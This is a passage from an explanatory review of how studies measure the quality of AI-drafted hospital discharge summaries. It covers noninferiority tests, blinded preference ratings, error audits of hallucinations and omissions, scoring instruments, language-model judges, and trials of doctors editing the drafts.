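Neither finding of "no significant difference" shows that the two kinds of summary are equally good. For its main question, the Imperial team planned a noninferiority test, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the new method and the old one. If even the worst value in the interval is within the acceptable amount, called the margin, the new method is noninferior.

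In symbols, suppose d is the new method's score minus the old one's, L is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for d, and M is the margin. The new method passes if

L > −M

Unlike a noninferiority test, an equivalence test also has an upper limit, so a new method can fail it by being much better. A noninferiority test suits AI drafts because a hospital might accept a slightly worse draft to save a doctor's time, and would probably not object to a better one.

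The UCSF quality scores can serve as an example, although that team didn't run this test. The model scored 0.10 points lower than the doctors. A rough calculation, which treats the two sets of scores as independent, gives an interval from 0.25 points lower to 0.05 points higher. On these data, the model would pass with a margin of 0.3 points but fail with a margin of 0.2. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could choose one that gives them the answer they want.

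Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that the London study covered admissions to five hospitals between September 2022 and September 2023. Yesil, a physician who founded a health AI company, calls it a trial, but it was a study of old records. It was published by Goldsmith and colleagues in JAMA Network Open in November 2026. Imperial's web page wrongly names the journal as JMIR AI, which published the group's pilot of 52 stays, by Carenzo and colleagues. The German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt gave its news report a more careful headline than Yesil's, *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* (2026) ("AI writes partly better discharge reports").

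The researchers used the model's summary for 645 stays and the doctor's original for the other 649. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries compared each summary with the full record and judged whether it was fit to sign. They accepted 92 percent of the model's summaries with minor changes or none, and 70 percent of the doctors'.

Yesil reports a difference of 22.2 percentage points and says the model met the noninferiority margin that the researchers had set in advance. Yesil doesn't give the margin, but the textbook 95 percent interval for samples of this size runs from about 18 to 26 points in the model's favor. Because the whole interval is above zero, the model would meet any noninferiority margin, and the result also shows that it did better.

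That interval is probably a little too narrow. If the 12 doctors shared the work evenly and read each summary once, a single strict or lenient reviewer would have determined the ratings for about 108 cases. But the interval would have to be more than five times as wide to reach zero, so this problem can't account for the result.

A bigger uncertainty is how the researchers decided which stays got which kind of summary. With nearly 650 stays in each group, a random split would make the groups very similar, but neither Imperial College London nor Yesil says the split was random. Yesil describes the differences in the other scores as "adjusted," so the researchers corrected for something. The assignment problem doesn't arise in the San Francisco and Groningen studies, because the reviewers saw both versions of the summary for every stay.

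A noninferiority test can also be easy to pass if the old method is poor. Reviewers approved 70 percent of the London doctors' summaries. If the margin had been 10 points, a model with 66 percent approval would have passed, even though reviewers would have rejected about a third of its drafts. GPT-4o mini passed so easily that this concern applies only to other studies.

The London model also did better on safety. The reviewers scored potential harm from missing or incorrect information separately for the summary's two sections. In the clinical summary, 26.2 percent of the model's drafts scored 3 or higher, against 45.1 percent of the doctors'. In the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8 percent for the model and 51.5 percent for the doctors. Yesil doesn't describe the scale, so it's hard to say how bad a 3 is or to compare these figures with UCSF's.

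The London reviewers rejected only 8 percent of the model's summaries, but gave 26.2 percent a harm score of at least 3 for the clinical section alone. So they rated at least 18 percent as both acceptable with minor changes at most and potentially harmful at that level. This makes sense if "minor" refers to the amount of editing. A doctor can change ramipril from 5 mg to 2.5 mg in a second, but has to notice the mistake first. The 92 percent acceptance rate is therefore a better measure of how little editing the drafts needed than of how safe they would be if nobody checked them.

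### Why the verdicts differ

Each hospital had its own model, prompt, doctors and reviewers, so any two studies differ in more than one way. Still, some possible explanations fit the results much better than others.

A better model probably helped at Stony Brook, where GPT-5.2 was nearly a year and a half newer than any model in the other studies. But model quality doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. In London, GPT-4o mini's summaries clearly beat the doctors', but those from the larger and more expensive GPT-4o only tied with the doctors' in Groningen. GPT-4o's results also varied by hospital. Reviewers in Stony Brook's own 2024 study found its summaries about as complete as the doctors', while Groningen's reviewers found them less complete.

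Length of stay doesn't explain the different results either. Doctors rated the model's summaries higher in London, where half the patients stayed three days or less, and at Stony Brook, where all of them stayed at least a week. They rated the two versions about equally in San Francisco, where stays were of intermediate length. Length may well still matter, because a long record is harder for both the model and the doctor to summarize, and the result depends on whose summaries get worse by more. Comparing short and long stays at a single hospital would be much better evidence, since the model, the prompt and the doctors would be the same.

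The prompt is a more promising explanation. Clinicians helped to design the drafting process in London and at Stony Brook in 2026, and doctors rated the model's summaries higher both times. In Groningen, the hospital had to use Epic's general-purpose prompt, which produced short summaries with gaps. The model's summaries at UCSF were also more concise but less comprehensive than the doctors'. In London, the model's summaries scored higher for both completeness and clarity. If the model tied with the doctors in Groningen and at UCSF mostly because it wrote too little, a few sentences of instructions might fix much of the problem.

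But the UCSF researchers had also refined their prompt on a separate set of 100 stays, so careful prompting doesn't guarantee that a model's summaries will be rated above doctors'. Mehri and colleagues point out that Epic's single prompt did about equally well across departments. The model's median total was 14 or 14.5 in every department except obstetrics and gynecology, where it was 13.75. Internal medicine, the specialty studied at Stony Brook, was among the highest. Nobody has yet given two prompts to the same model at the same hospital and had blinded doctors compare the results with summaries written by doctors.

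The model lost narrowly to the doctors in Groningen and won clearly in London, and the quality of the doctors' summaries probably explains more of that difference than anything about the model. Groningen's reviewers trusted the model's text in 532 of their 584 verdicts, or 91 percent, and London's reviewers found 92 percent of the model's summaries acceptable. The reviewers were answering different questions, so the close match is partly luck, but the models seem to have done about equally well in the two cities. The doctors' summaries scored 98 percent in Groningen and 70 percent in London, which accounts for almost the entire difference between the two results.

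There are good reasons to think the London summaries really were weaker. The most junior doctors write most discharge summaries in UK hospitals, and earlier audits found that the plan for the GP was often missing. The London doctors also got their worst harm scores on the plan. Groningen's sample contained only letters that a doctor had finished, which may have left out the hasty ones.

The London reviewers may also have been stricter, or their question may have been harder to say yes to. A reviewer could trust a letter full of abbreviations and still want to tidy it before signing. We can't tell from the published scores whether the summaries were weaker or the reviewers were stricter. To find out, one group of reviewers could grade doctors' summaries from several hospitals, which wouldn't require a language model.

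Ceiling effects can explain part of the tie in Groningen but not the one at UCSF. A ceiling effect occurs when so many scores are at or near the maximum that the scale can't show a difference. In Groningen, at least half of the doctors' summaries and at least half of the model's got full marks for correctness, so a small difference between the two groups might not have shown up in the scores. Mehri and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. At UCSF, the average quality scores were below 4 out of 5, which left plenty of room for higher scores.

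Even in Groningen, the scale was sensitive enough to detect the differences in completeness and conciseness. The tie on correctness is more doubtful, partly but not only because of a ceiling effect.

### What the reviewers could check

The Groningen reviewers had no access to the patients' records, so they could have missed a plausible mistake, like the one in the invented patient's ramipril dose, and not marked the summary down for it.

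The team had told the reviewers to look for hallucinations, and the reviewers reported none in 292 summaries. By the rule of three, that would put the true rate below about 1 percent, but only if the reviewers could recognize every hallucination they read. They didn't have the record, so they could recognize only implausible hallucinations and would miss a plausible one, such as an invented cardiology appointment in two weeks.

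Reviewers who have read the record do find such errors. The UCSF hospitalists found an average of nearly three errors of all kinds per model narrative. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, a New York University study, hospitalists spent ten minutes with each record before comparing the two versions. They found more confabulations (hallucinations) in the model-drafted text, even though residents had already edited both versions. The Groningen tool very likely made some such errors too.

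Mehri and colleagues argue that reading a summary without the record is realistic, because primary care doctors often have to do the same. This is a good defense of the trust question, which measures whether a summary convinces the person who will rely on it, but a poor one of the correctness score, because a wrong summary is more dangerous when it convinces the next doctor than when it raises suspicion.

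Completeness is also hard to judge without the record. The reviewers had two summaries of each stay, so the easiest way to notice a gap in one was to find the missing fact in the other. Since the doctors' summaries were longer, this would usually have exposed gaps in the model's. The model's lower score therefore reflects real differences between the two texts, but neither score measures how much of the record the summaries covered.

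Checking against the record is also biased, this time against the doctors. If a doctor adds something true from memory or a phone call, a reviewer who can't find it in the notes may count it as a hallucination. That could partly explain why the UCSF doctors seemed to hallucinate about as often as the model. In Groningen, the same extra knowledge would have helped the doctors by making their summaries look more complete.

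So access to the record could explain some of the gap between Groningen and London. For it to explain the whole gap, the London reviewers would have had to use the record to find a great many errors in the doctors' summaries and hardly any in the model's. It can't explain why the London and San Francisco results differed, because reviewers had the record in both places.

### The limits of blinded preferences

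Reviewers can sometimes tell which version a model wrote even when the author's name is hidden. The UCSF narratives by doctors contained more abbreviations and more blanked-out names, which could have revealed that doctors wrote them. In Groningen, a reviewer who had seen a few dozen pairs might have noticed that one version was always about the same length. Mehri and colleagues accept that clinicians may recognize a model's style. In the group's earlier work, clinicians correctly identified most of the model's summaries.

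The effect on the scores is hard to predict. A reviewer who distrusts AI could mark down any text that sounds like it, and one who likes AI could mark it up. In the Groningen group's earlier study, the clinicians usually recognized the model's text but trusted it about as much as the doctors', so recognition doesn't necessarily cause bias. We can't tell from this how much of the later difference in trust came from style, but the 20 summaries with serious gaps suggest that at least some of it came from content.

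The UCSF reviewers found the model's narratives more concise and more coherent but didn't prefer them overall. This supports the earlier evidence from Stony Brook that doctors can enjoy a well-written summary without assuming it is complete.

The choice of reviewers also matters. London's 12 doctors write discharge summaries as part of their job, so they are good judges of whether they would sign one. But the people who have to act on the summaries are mostly GPs, who often disagree with hospital doctors about what makes a good one. Imperial College London says its team will next study whether GPs find the model's summaries useful and easy to work with. The mixed panels at UCSF and Stony Brook are better in this respect.

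The most serious limit of measuring preferences is that every case counts equally, however much is at stake. Perfect blinding and ideal reviewers would not fix this. Suppose a model's summary is slightly easier to read than the doctor's in 19 cases out of 20, but in the twentieth it leaves out a lung nodule that turns out to be cancer. The model would win 95 percent of the comparisons, but a hospital might still be right to prefer the doctors' summaries.

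The UCSF results are a real example of this problem. The reviewers had no clear preference between the two versions, but they gave the model's narratives more than twice the overall harm score. If the team had asked only which version the reviewers preferred, it would have missed the difference in harm.

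## Counting errors against the patient's record

The UCSF team found that difference because its hospitalists also checked the narratives against the notes, a method called an error audit. Unlike a preference rating, an audit needs only one summary and the patient's record, and it produces a list of specific errors that others can look up and dispute.

An auditor splits the summary into statements and looks for each one in the record, then searches the record for facts the summary left out, like the invented patient's lung nodule. The second search can be very slow when the hospital stay was long.

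### An audit of emergency department summaries

Williams and colleagues audited AI-written summaries of visits to UCSF's emergency department and sorted the errors into omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. They published the results in June 2025, but the summaries came from June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Both versions were more than three years old by late 2026, so the error rates are not a guide to current models.

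The researchers randomly picked 100 of about 202,000 visits between 2012 and 2023 in which adults went home from the emergency department. The model's task was fairly easy. For each visit, it received only the emergency doctor's note, and the notes had a median length of about 800 words. The researchers prompted it to write a discharge summary without adding anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents then checked ten parts of each summary, from the presenting complaint to the plan. They settled disagreements by discussion and consulted a senior physician when necessary.

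| Share of 100 summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10% | 33% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |

The better model's summaries contained far fewer inaccuracies and fewer hallucinations, but they left out relevant information almost as often. They were also shorter, with a median of 235 words against about 370, which may be part of the reason.

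The study's design caused some of GPT-4's hallucinations. UCSF had used software to remove identifying details from the notes, and it sometimes blanked out medical information too. GPT-4 filled in these blanks 15 times, for example with the word "headache." This error wouldn't happen with an ordinary note. Many of the other hallucinations were about what should happen next, including 11 in which GPT-4 mentioned specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged.

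Excluding errors about blanked-out text and follow-up raises the share of error-free summaries from 33 to 47 percent. Williams and colleagues point out that the invented instructions were often appropriate for the patient. That is a fair defense of standard advice, such as coming back if a fever develops, but a weaker one of an invented rheumatology appointment, because the patient may wait for an appointment letter that never comes.

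Kornblith, the senior emergency physician on the team, scored each GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, where 1 means mild distress or inconvenience. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42.

A low average can hide a few dangerous errors among many trivial ones. Three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse. In one, GPT-4 filled in a blank by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. In another, it left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke, and in the third, it left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye.

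Blanked-out text did not cause those two omissions. At a rate of two in 100, a department with roughly 17,000 similar visits a year would produce more than 300 summaries with such omissions. But with only two cases, the true rate could be well below 1 percent or as high as 7 percent.

The residents' agreement before discussion was 95.8 percent for inaccuracies, 93.6 percent for hallucinations and 91.9 percent for omissions. These figures appear to count each of a summary's ten parts separately, and high agreement was easy to reach because most parts had no errors. The residents eventually listed 64 omissions among the 1,000 parts of GPT-4's summaries. If they had first disagreed about 8 percent of those parts, that would be 80 disagreements, more than the final number of omissions.

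### The 12 percent figure from Mount Sinai

In a more recent audit, a 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues examined a tool built into the EHR at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system in New York. The following figures come from a summary of the preprint, Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The 12 percent in that title is a percentage of individual statements, not of summaries.

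The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automatic detector that split each summary into small factual claims and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. Those contained 40,452 claims, or about 60 per summary, and the detector flagged 11.79 percent of them, or about seven per summary.

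The detector's mistakes could change the figure noticeably. It agreed with the physicians on all but nine of the 295 statements in the five test summaries (96.95 percent). If it was equally unreliable on the other summaries, the true rate would be about 9 percent if all nine were false alarms, or about 15 percent if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also a very small test, even with 295 statements, because statements from the same summary probably resemble each other.

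The tool is Epic's Inpatient Insights, which doesn't write discharge summaries. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* lists it separately from the company's discharge summary tool. According to HMH Maestro (2026), a website for hospital staff who use Epic's software, Inpatient Insights helps clinicians on their rounds by summarizing new patients, notes and recent events. A different tool, Draft Hospital Course, writes the narrative part of a discharge summary. Mount Sinai's 12 percent is therefore an error rate for summaries that staff read to catch up during a patient's stay.

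The audit is still somewhat relevant to discharge summaries because both tools have to condense hospital notes, though they need different ones. Inpatient Insights used an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes, which Yesil Science calls "cherry-picking." That seems harsh for a tool partly meant to report recent events, which may appear in only a few notes. Using so few notes would be a serious fault in a discharge summary, which has to cover the whole stay.

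The researchers also compared 385 summaries with a second version the tool had generated. Only 37.9 percent of the pairs had the same meaning. Yesil Science doesn't say whether staff had added notes in between, which would explain some of the differences. If the tool varied this much with the same notes, an audit of one draft would be a poor guide to the next draft a doctor generated.

In a survey at Mount Sinai, 45.9 percent of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool's text with little verification. That share is worryingly high if about seven statements in a typical summary really are unsupported, though Yesil Science takes it as a sign of distrust because it's less than half.

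### Why error rates can't be ranked without their units

Even a single summary can have several error rates. The invented patient's summary has four sentences, two of which contain an error, so its error rate per sentence is 50 percent. An auditor could also split it into nine smaller claims:

1. She is a 74-year-old woman.
2. She came in with pneumonia.
3. She recovered on antibiotics.
4. Her doctors stopped ramipril on day 2.
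5. They did so because her kidney function had worsened.
6. They later restarted it.
7. The new dose is 5 mg once a day.
8. She continues apixaban 5 mg twice a day.
9. She has a cardiology appointment in two weeks.

Claims 7 and 9 are wrong, so the error rate per claim is 22 percent. The share of summaries with at least one error is 100 percent. Neither figure includes the missing lung nodule, because an omission isn't one of the summary's claims.

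The same problem makes the two hospital audits look misleading side by side. Mount Sinai's 12 percent seems much better than the 42 percent for GPT-4 in the emergency department. Putting the two results into the same units reverses the order:

| | GPT-4, emergency department | Inpatient Insights, Mount Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 42% of summaries | 11.79% of statements |
| Summaries | 100 | 671 |
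| Hallucinations counted | 48 | About 4,770 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.48 | 7.1 |
| Hallucinations per statement | About 2%, assuming 25 statements per summary | 11.79% |

When both tools are measured in the same unit, the one with the lower published figure had many more hallucinations, whichever of the two units is used. If its hallucinations were spread randomly among the statements, nearly every summary would contain at least one. They probably cluster in some summaries, so the actual share of summaries with a hallucination is likely to be lower.

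Even with the units converted, the audits don't show that Inpatient Insights is worse than GPT-4. GPT-4 had only one short note to summarize, and human reviewers checked its text, while software checked the text at Mount Sinai. Yesil Science doesn't say whether the detector counted inaccuracies as hallucinations.

The number of reviewers matters too. Suppose two reviewers check 100 summaries and mark those with omissions. One marks 20 and the other marks 22, but they have only 12 in common. The researchers could correctly report 12 percent if they count only the summaries that both reviewers marked, 21 percent if they average the two reviewers' counts, or 30 percent if one reviewer's mark is enough.

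Disagreements like this happen even when reviewers only have to decide whether a record supports a statement. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, cite earlier work in which clinicians agreed on this task at most 88.5 percent of the time. The remaining 11.5 percent, where they disagreed, is about as large as the Mount Sinai error rate. When the doctors using the drafts report the errors, as in a Stanford pilot that the medical news service epocrates covered, the error rate also depends on what busy doctors notice and bother to report.

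### Word-overlap scores

Because audits take so long, developers of summarization software have often used automatic scores instead. The best-known, ROUGE, measures how many words or phrases a generated text shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. In its simplest form, with a words in one text, b words in the other and m words in common, the score is

2m / (a + b)

A perfect match scores 1. Suppose a doctor wrote, "The scan did not show a clot in her lungs," and a model made the dangerous error of writing, "The scan did show a clot in her lungs." The sentences have ten and nine words, with nine in common, so the model scores 18/19, or 0.95. A second model correctly wrote, "No clot in either lung," but scores only 4/15, or 0.27, because just two of its five words, "clot" and "in," appear in the doctor's sentence.

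GPT-4 made a mistake like this in the emergency department audit. One of its summaries described a HINTS exam, an eye-movement test that helps doctors tell a stroke from an inner ear problem, as positive when it was negative. One wrong word in a 235-word summary would hardly change the overlap score.

Using doctors' own summaries as the reference text is another problem, because they often leave out important facts. A model loses points for including a fact that the doctor forgot. If the doctor's summary omitted the invented patient's lung nodule, a model could raise its score by omitting it too.

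BERTScore, a newer measure, uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, so it can recognize some paraphrases. But in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues say that both BERTScore and ROUGE are insensitive to factual accuracy and that, in their earlier work, both correlated poorly with human ratings of medical text. *Expert evaluation of large language models for clinical dialogue summarization* (2025) also concluded that ROUGE may be unreliable for clinical summaries. These scores can still help a developer notice that a model's output has changed completely, but they can't replace a check against the record.

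### The Wisconsin scorecard

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin, working with Epic, developed a scorecard for physicians who check a model's summary against the original notes. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes this scorecard, the PDSQI-9. It has nine items:

- accuracy
- thoroughness
- usefulness
- organization
- clarity
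- brevity
- citations to the notes
- synthesis, meaning how well the summary draws the facts together
- stigmatizing language

Physicians answer yes or no for stigmatizing language and score the other items from 1 to 5.

For accuracy, a fact that was once correct but is now out of date counts as an error, so the invented summary would lose points for its old ramipril dose. If the model repeats a mistake from a doctor's note, that doesn't count against it. For thoroughness, the most serious omissions are facts that would require somebody to act. One such omission, like the lung nodule, lowers the score to 3, and more than one lowers it to 1.

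The team tested the scorecard on 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits, the kind a doctor might read before an appointment, not on discharge summaries. Each summary covered three to five visits, and the notes had a median length of about 3,000 words. Some prompts told the models to make errors so that there would be bad summaries to detect. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, which took about ten minutes each.

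Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 means perfect consistency. That is high, but it describes the average score of several physicians, and averaging cancels out some of their individual differences. The standard formula for working back from the average of k raters to a single one is

r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1)rₖ)

The calculation used five physicians' scores. The reliability of one physician's scores is about 0.57, and only about 0.43 for accuracy and for thoroughness, the items most relevant to safety. A hospital that asks one physician to grade each summary should therefore expect much lower reliability than the headline figure.

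Long hospital stays would probably make this harder. As the notes got longer, the models' thoroughness scores fell and the physicians' varied more. The notes for a stay of two or three weeks can be far longer than any in this test.

The citation item also makes the scorecard unsuitable for comparing models with doctors. A summary without citations gets the lowest score on that item, and doctors don't normally cite the notes.

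### A language model as the judge

Croxford and colleagues gave several language models the scorecard and the same notes and summaries that the physicians had read. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model, performed best when it was also given five example evaluations. On 40 summaries held back for testing, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians'. Each evaluation took about 22 seconds and cost 5 cents.

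This is a good result for a cheap, fast check, but it too comes from combined scores. The researchers compared the median score of seven physicians with that of seven model runs. A single run would probably be less reliable.

The model was also lenient, usually giving the same score as the physicians or one point more. If a hospital flagged every summary with a thoroughness score of 3 or lower, it would catch a summary that the physicians scored 3 for omitting a lung nodule, but would miss it if the model scored it 4.

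UW Health, the university's health system, announced in a press release, *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (November 25, 2026), that the scorecard and the judge were available free on Epic's open-source repository, including to hospitals that aren't Epic customers. The judge flags poor summaries but doesn't correct them. UW Health uses the scorecard to test summarization tools before releasing them to clinicians and to monitor those already in use. Epic has added the scorecard to its own evaluation tools, so the company is now grading its products with an instrument it helped to design, though outsiders can check the published rules and software.

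Pakull and colleagues, whose study appeared three weeks before the press release, are much less optimistic about AI judges. They tested six models on German texts from a university hospital, including summaries of medical reports and pairs of discharge summaries. In letters to cancer patients, the best judge at finding errors missed 10 percent of the errors that experts considered major or critical, and it raised many false alarms. The worst configuration found only 13 percent of these errors.

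For the discharge summaries, a judge had to choose between a doctor's version and a model's. The experts favored the doctor's version in 84.6 percent of comparisons. This is close to the reverse of the Stony Brook result, although one of the questions was which version a human had written. The judge that Pakull and colleagues chose favored the doctor's version in only 66.3 percent. All six models leaned toward model-written text when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. A hospital that used such a judge to compare AI drafts with doctors' summaries would tend to overrate the drafts.

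The two groups also disagree about how detailed a judge's instructions should be. Croxford and colleagues say a precise rubric is essential, but most of the German team's judges did worse when the prompt contained detailed rules for each criterion. The choice of models could explain some of the difference, because Pakull and colleagues tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, which excludes o3-mini. Still, their results are a good reason for a hospital to test a judge on its own discharge summaries before relying on the judge's scores.

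### Automatic grading in Salford

Salford Royal Hospital in England used a language model to grade discharge summaries that doctors had written. The hospital had been running a project to improve its summaries since 2017, and clinicians had graded an average of 47 a month by hand, spending more than eight minutes on each. In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Meta's Llama 4 Scout on these grades.

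They had 1,876 graded summaries and used three text boxes from each. For every box, the model had to predict whether the clinician had rated the text "perfect":

| Text box | Rated "perfect" by clinicians | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions for GP | 69.5% | 93.2% |
| Medication changes | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Advice for patients and carers | 59.7% | 91.7% |

The results for the first and third boxes are good. For medication changes, the model's 85.4 percent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "perfect" would have been right 90.3 percent of the time across the whole data set. The published results for that box are also not quite consistent. The model recognized 97.1 percent of the perfect texts and 73.0 percent of the others, which gives an overall accuracy of 85.4 percent only if about half the test texts were perfect. These problems are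 unfortunate because medication changes are among the details that doctors' summaries most often leave out.

The models' great advantage is speed. They processed 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes, a job that would have taken clinicians about 15,000 hours. This speed makes larger samples practical, and larger samples make trends easier to see. If 70 percent of summaries are perfect, the result from a monthly sample of 47 will typically vary by chance by up to 13 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 summaries a month, this falls to about 3 points. An apparent drop in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared when the team used the larger sample.

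But this kind of grading isn't an error audit, because the model's only input is the text of the summary. It can learn that a good "Actions for GP" box contains clear, specific requests, but it can't detect whether the hospital forgot to request a repeat scan. It would probably also give a good grade to a clearly written medication change with the wrong dose.

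## Experiments in which doctors edit the draft

The Stony Brook researchers want a doctor to check and correct what the model writes. The quality of the draft the next clinician receives would then depend on the editing as well as on the model. Most comparisons assess drafts before anyone has edited them. Imperial College London says it designed its drafts for a clinician to edit before sign-off, but the reviewers in its study of 1,294 stays scored them unedited.

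Three experiments did include the editing. Takayama, Sado and colleagues ran a small randomized trial with eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital (*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 2026). Song, Park and colleagues timed emergency physicians from Yonsei University in Seoul (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 2025). Small, Austrian and colleagues measured how much residents (doctors in specialist training) changed each text (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, 2025). Theirs is the New York University (NYU) study in which hospitalists found more hallucinations in the model-drafted text.

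### How the experiments worked

The Kyoto team randomized 21 physicians in February and March 2025. Four dropped out for lack of time before they knew which group they were in. Of the rest, eight worked from drafts and nine wrote without them. Each physician wrote a discharge summary and then a discharge referral (a letter handing the patient over to another doctor) for each of six invented patients, who had problems such as a cataract or a detached retina. Both groups had templates with the same structure and could copy text from the record. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts, so they could compare them with the edited versions and with what the other group wrote.

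The drafting tool, CocktailAI, finds facts in the record and puts them into a template. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that the team chose for its speed. By late 2026, that model was far behind the best ones. The hospital's eye department had developed CocktailAI with a company, Fitting Cloud, and the ethics board of that company's parent firm ruled that the study didn't need its approval. The team registered the trial six months after it ended, but says it had fixed the analysis plan before anyone enrolled.

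Five of the paper's authors rated the documents without being told who had written them. Only one rater scored each case, so readers can't check whether a second ophthalmologist would have agreed. Two of the raters had also written the cases, and together they scored three of the six.

In Seoul, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 real cases. After an hour's break, they did the same 50 cases again in a different order, with the model's draft already in the window. The model was a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that the team had trained further on medical text and on 592 of the hospital's own cases, and it ran on the hospital's own computers. Three other physicians then rated the handwritten notes, the unedited drafts and the reviewed drafts, labeled only A, B and C. Every physician wrote by hand first, so although Song and colleagues call the design randomized,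 only the order of the cases and of the versions was random.

In the NYU experiment, ten residents edited existing hospital courses instead of writing them from scratch. The team collected two hospital courses for each of 100 general medicine stays of 4 to 8 days, one by the patient's own doctors and one from an early version of Epic's drafting tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each text, and they weren't told which one the model had written. They were asked to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (hallucinations and other errors).

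### Time

The Kyoto doctors who worked without a draft took about seven and a half minutes per discharge summary. Those who started from a draft were 59 seconds faster on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so the trial doesn't establish that the drafts saved time (p = 0.18).

That estimate comes from a linear mixed model, a type of regression that allows for the fact that some doctors are quicker than others:

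time = a + b × draft + c × experience + u + e

Here "draft" is 1 for doctors who had a draft and 0 for the rest, and "experience" separates junior residents from everyone else. The term u is each doctor's tendency to be fast or slow, and e is the remaining variation between summaries. The effect of the draft, b, is −59.4 seconds.

Takayama and colleagues also ran a simpler regression without u. It gives the same estimate of 59 seconds but a narrower interval, from 1 to 118 seconds faster, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The simpler regression treats six summaries by one doctor as if six different doctors had written them, so it overstates the precision of the estimate. Judging by the two intervals, the 102 summaries contained about as much information as 50 independent ones. If drafts do save a minute, a trial of this kind would need roughly 70 doctors to have an 80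 percent chance of detecting the saving.

For the referrals, the doctors with drafts took 53 seconds longer than the others, who took just under three minutes. This difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.08). For the two documents combined, the drafts saved six or seven seconds per patient.

Takayama and colleagues suspect that a rigid template suits a standardized summary better than a referral, which doctors like to phrase in their own way. The order of the tasks may also have mattered, because everyone wrote the summary first. A doctor who had just written it without a draft knew the case well and could probably write the referral quickly, while a doctor who was given drafts had to check a second one.

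The time saving in Seoul was much larger. The median time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32.0 seconds with a draft. In a mixed model that allowed for differences between physicians and cases, writing with a draft took 43 percent as long as writing without one (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 47 percent). The saving was largest for notes on patients who had seen at least one specialist.

Some of that saving surely came from the order of the tasks. The physicians had written up the same patients an hour or two before they saw the drafts, and by then they had 50 cases' worth of practice with the software. Song and colleagues shuffled the cases to reduce the effect of memory but acknowledge that it may have remained. They could have removed most of the problem by giving half the physicians the drafts first.

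Even if the whole saving is real, it is about half a minute on a note that takes little more than a minute, so it is a poor guide to the time saved on a summary of a three-week stay. Time logs from hospitals that already use such tools are better evidence of how much time doctors save on a ward.

### Quality of the reviewed drafts

| Average rating | Doctor alone | Unedited draft | Reviewed draft |
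|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, summaries (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto, referrals (0 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Seoul, completeness (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, correctness (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul, conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, clinical usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

In both experiments the reviewed drafts scored higher than the doctors' own text on everything in the table, but they clearly improved quality only for referrals, which seemed to take longer with the drafts. The advantage for referrals was 1.17 points, with an interval of 0.41 to 1.93. In Kyoto, the mixed model puts the reviewed summaries 0.84 points above the doctors' own, with an interval from 0.24 points lower to 1.91 higher, which isn't significant (p = 0.12).

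Editing made a big difference in Kyoto. Unedited summaries scored 6.0, which was 1.8 points below reviewed ones and also below those doctors wrote alone. The 48 unedited summaries were eight drafts for each of six cases. The team had set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most likely next word every time, so the eight drafts of each case were probably almost identical, and the score is in effect based on only six texts.

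The Kyoto raters correctly identified the source of 75.9 percent of the summaries written by doctors alone and 60.4 percent of the reviewed drafts, while random guessing among three groups would get about a third right. Since the raters also co-wrote a paper about a tool their department had helped to build, I'd want independent raters to repeat the scoring before relying on a gap of less than a point.

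In the Seoul ratings, by contrast, the unedited drafts scored highest on completeness and correctness, and physicians' editing slightly lowered both scores. Editing made the notes more concise, but cutting text can easily remove a relevant fact. For patients who had seen a specialist, the raters found the unedited draft more useful than the edited version.

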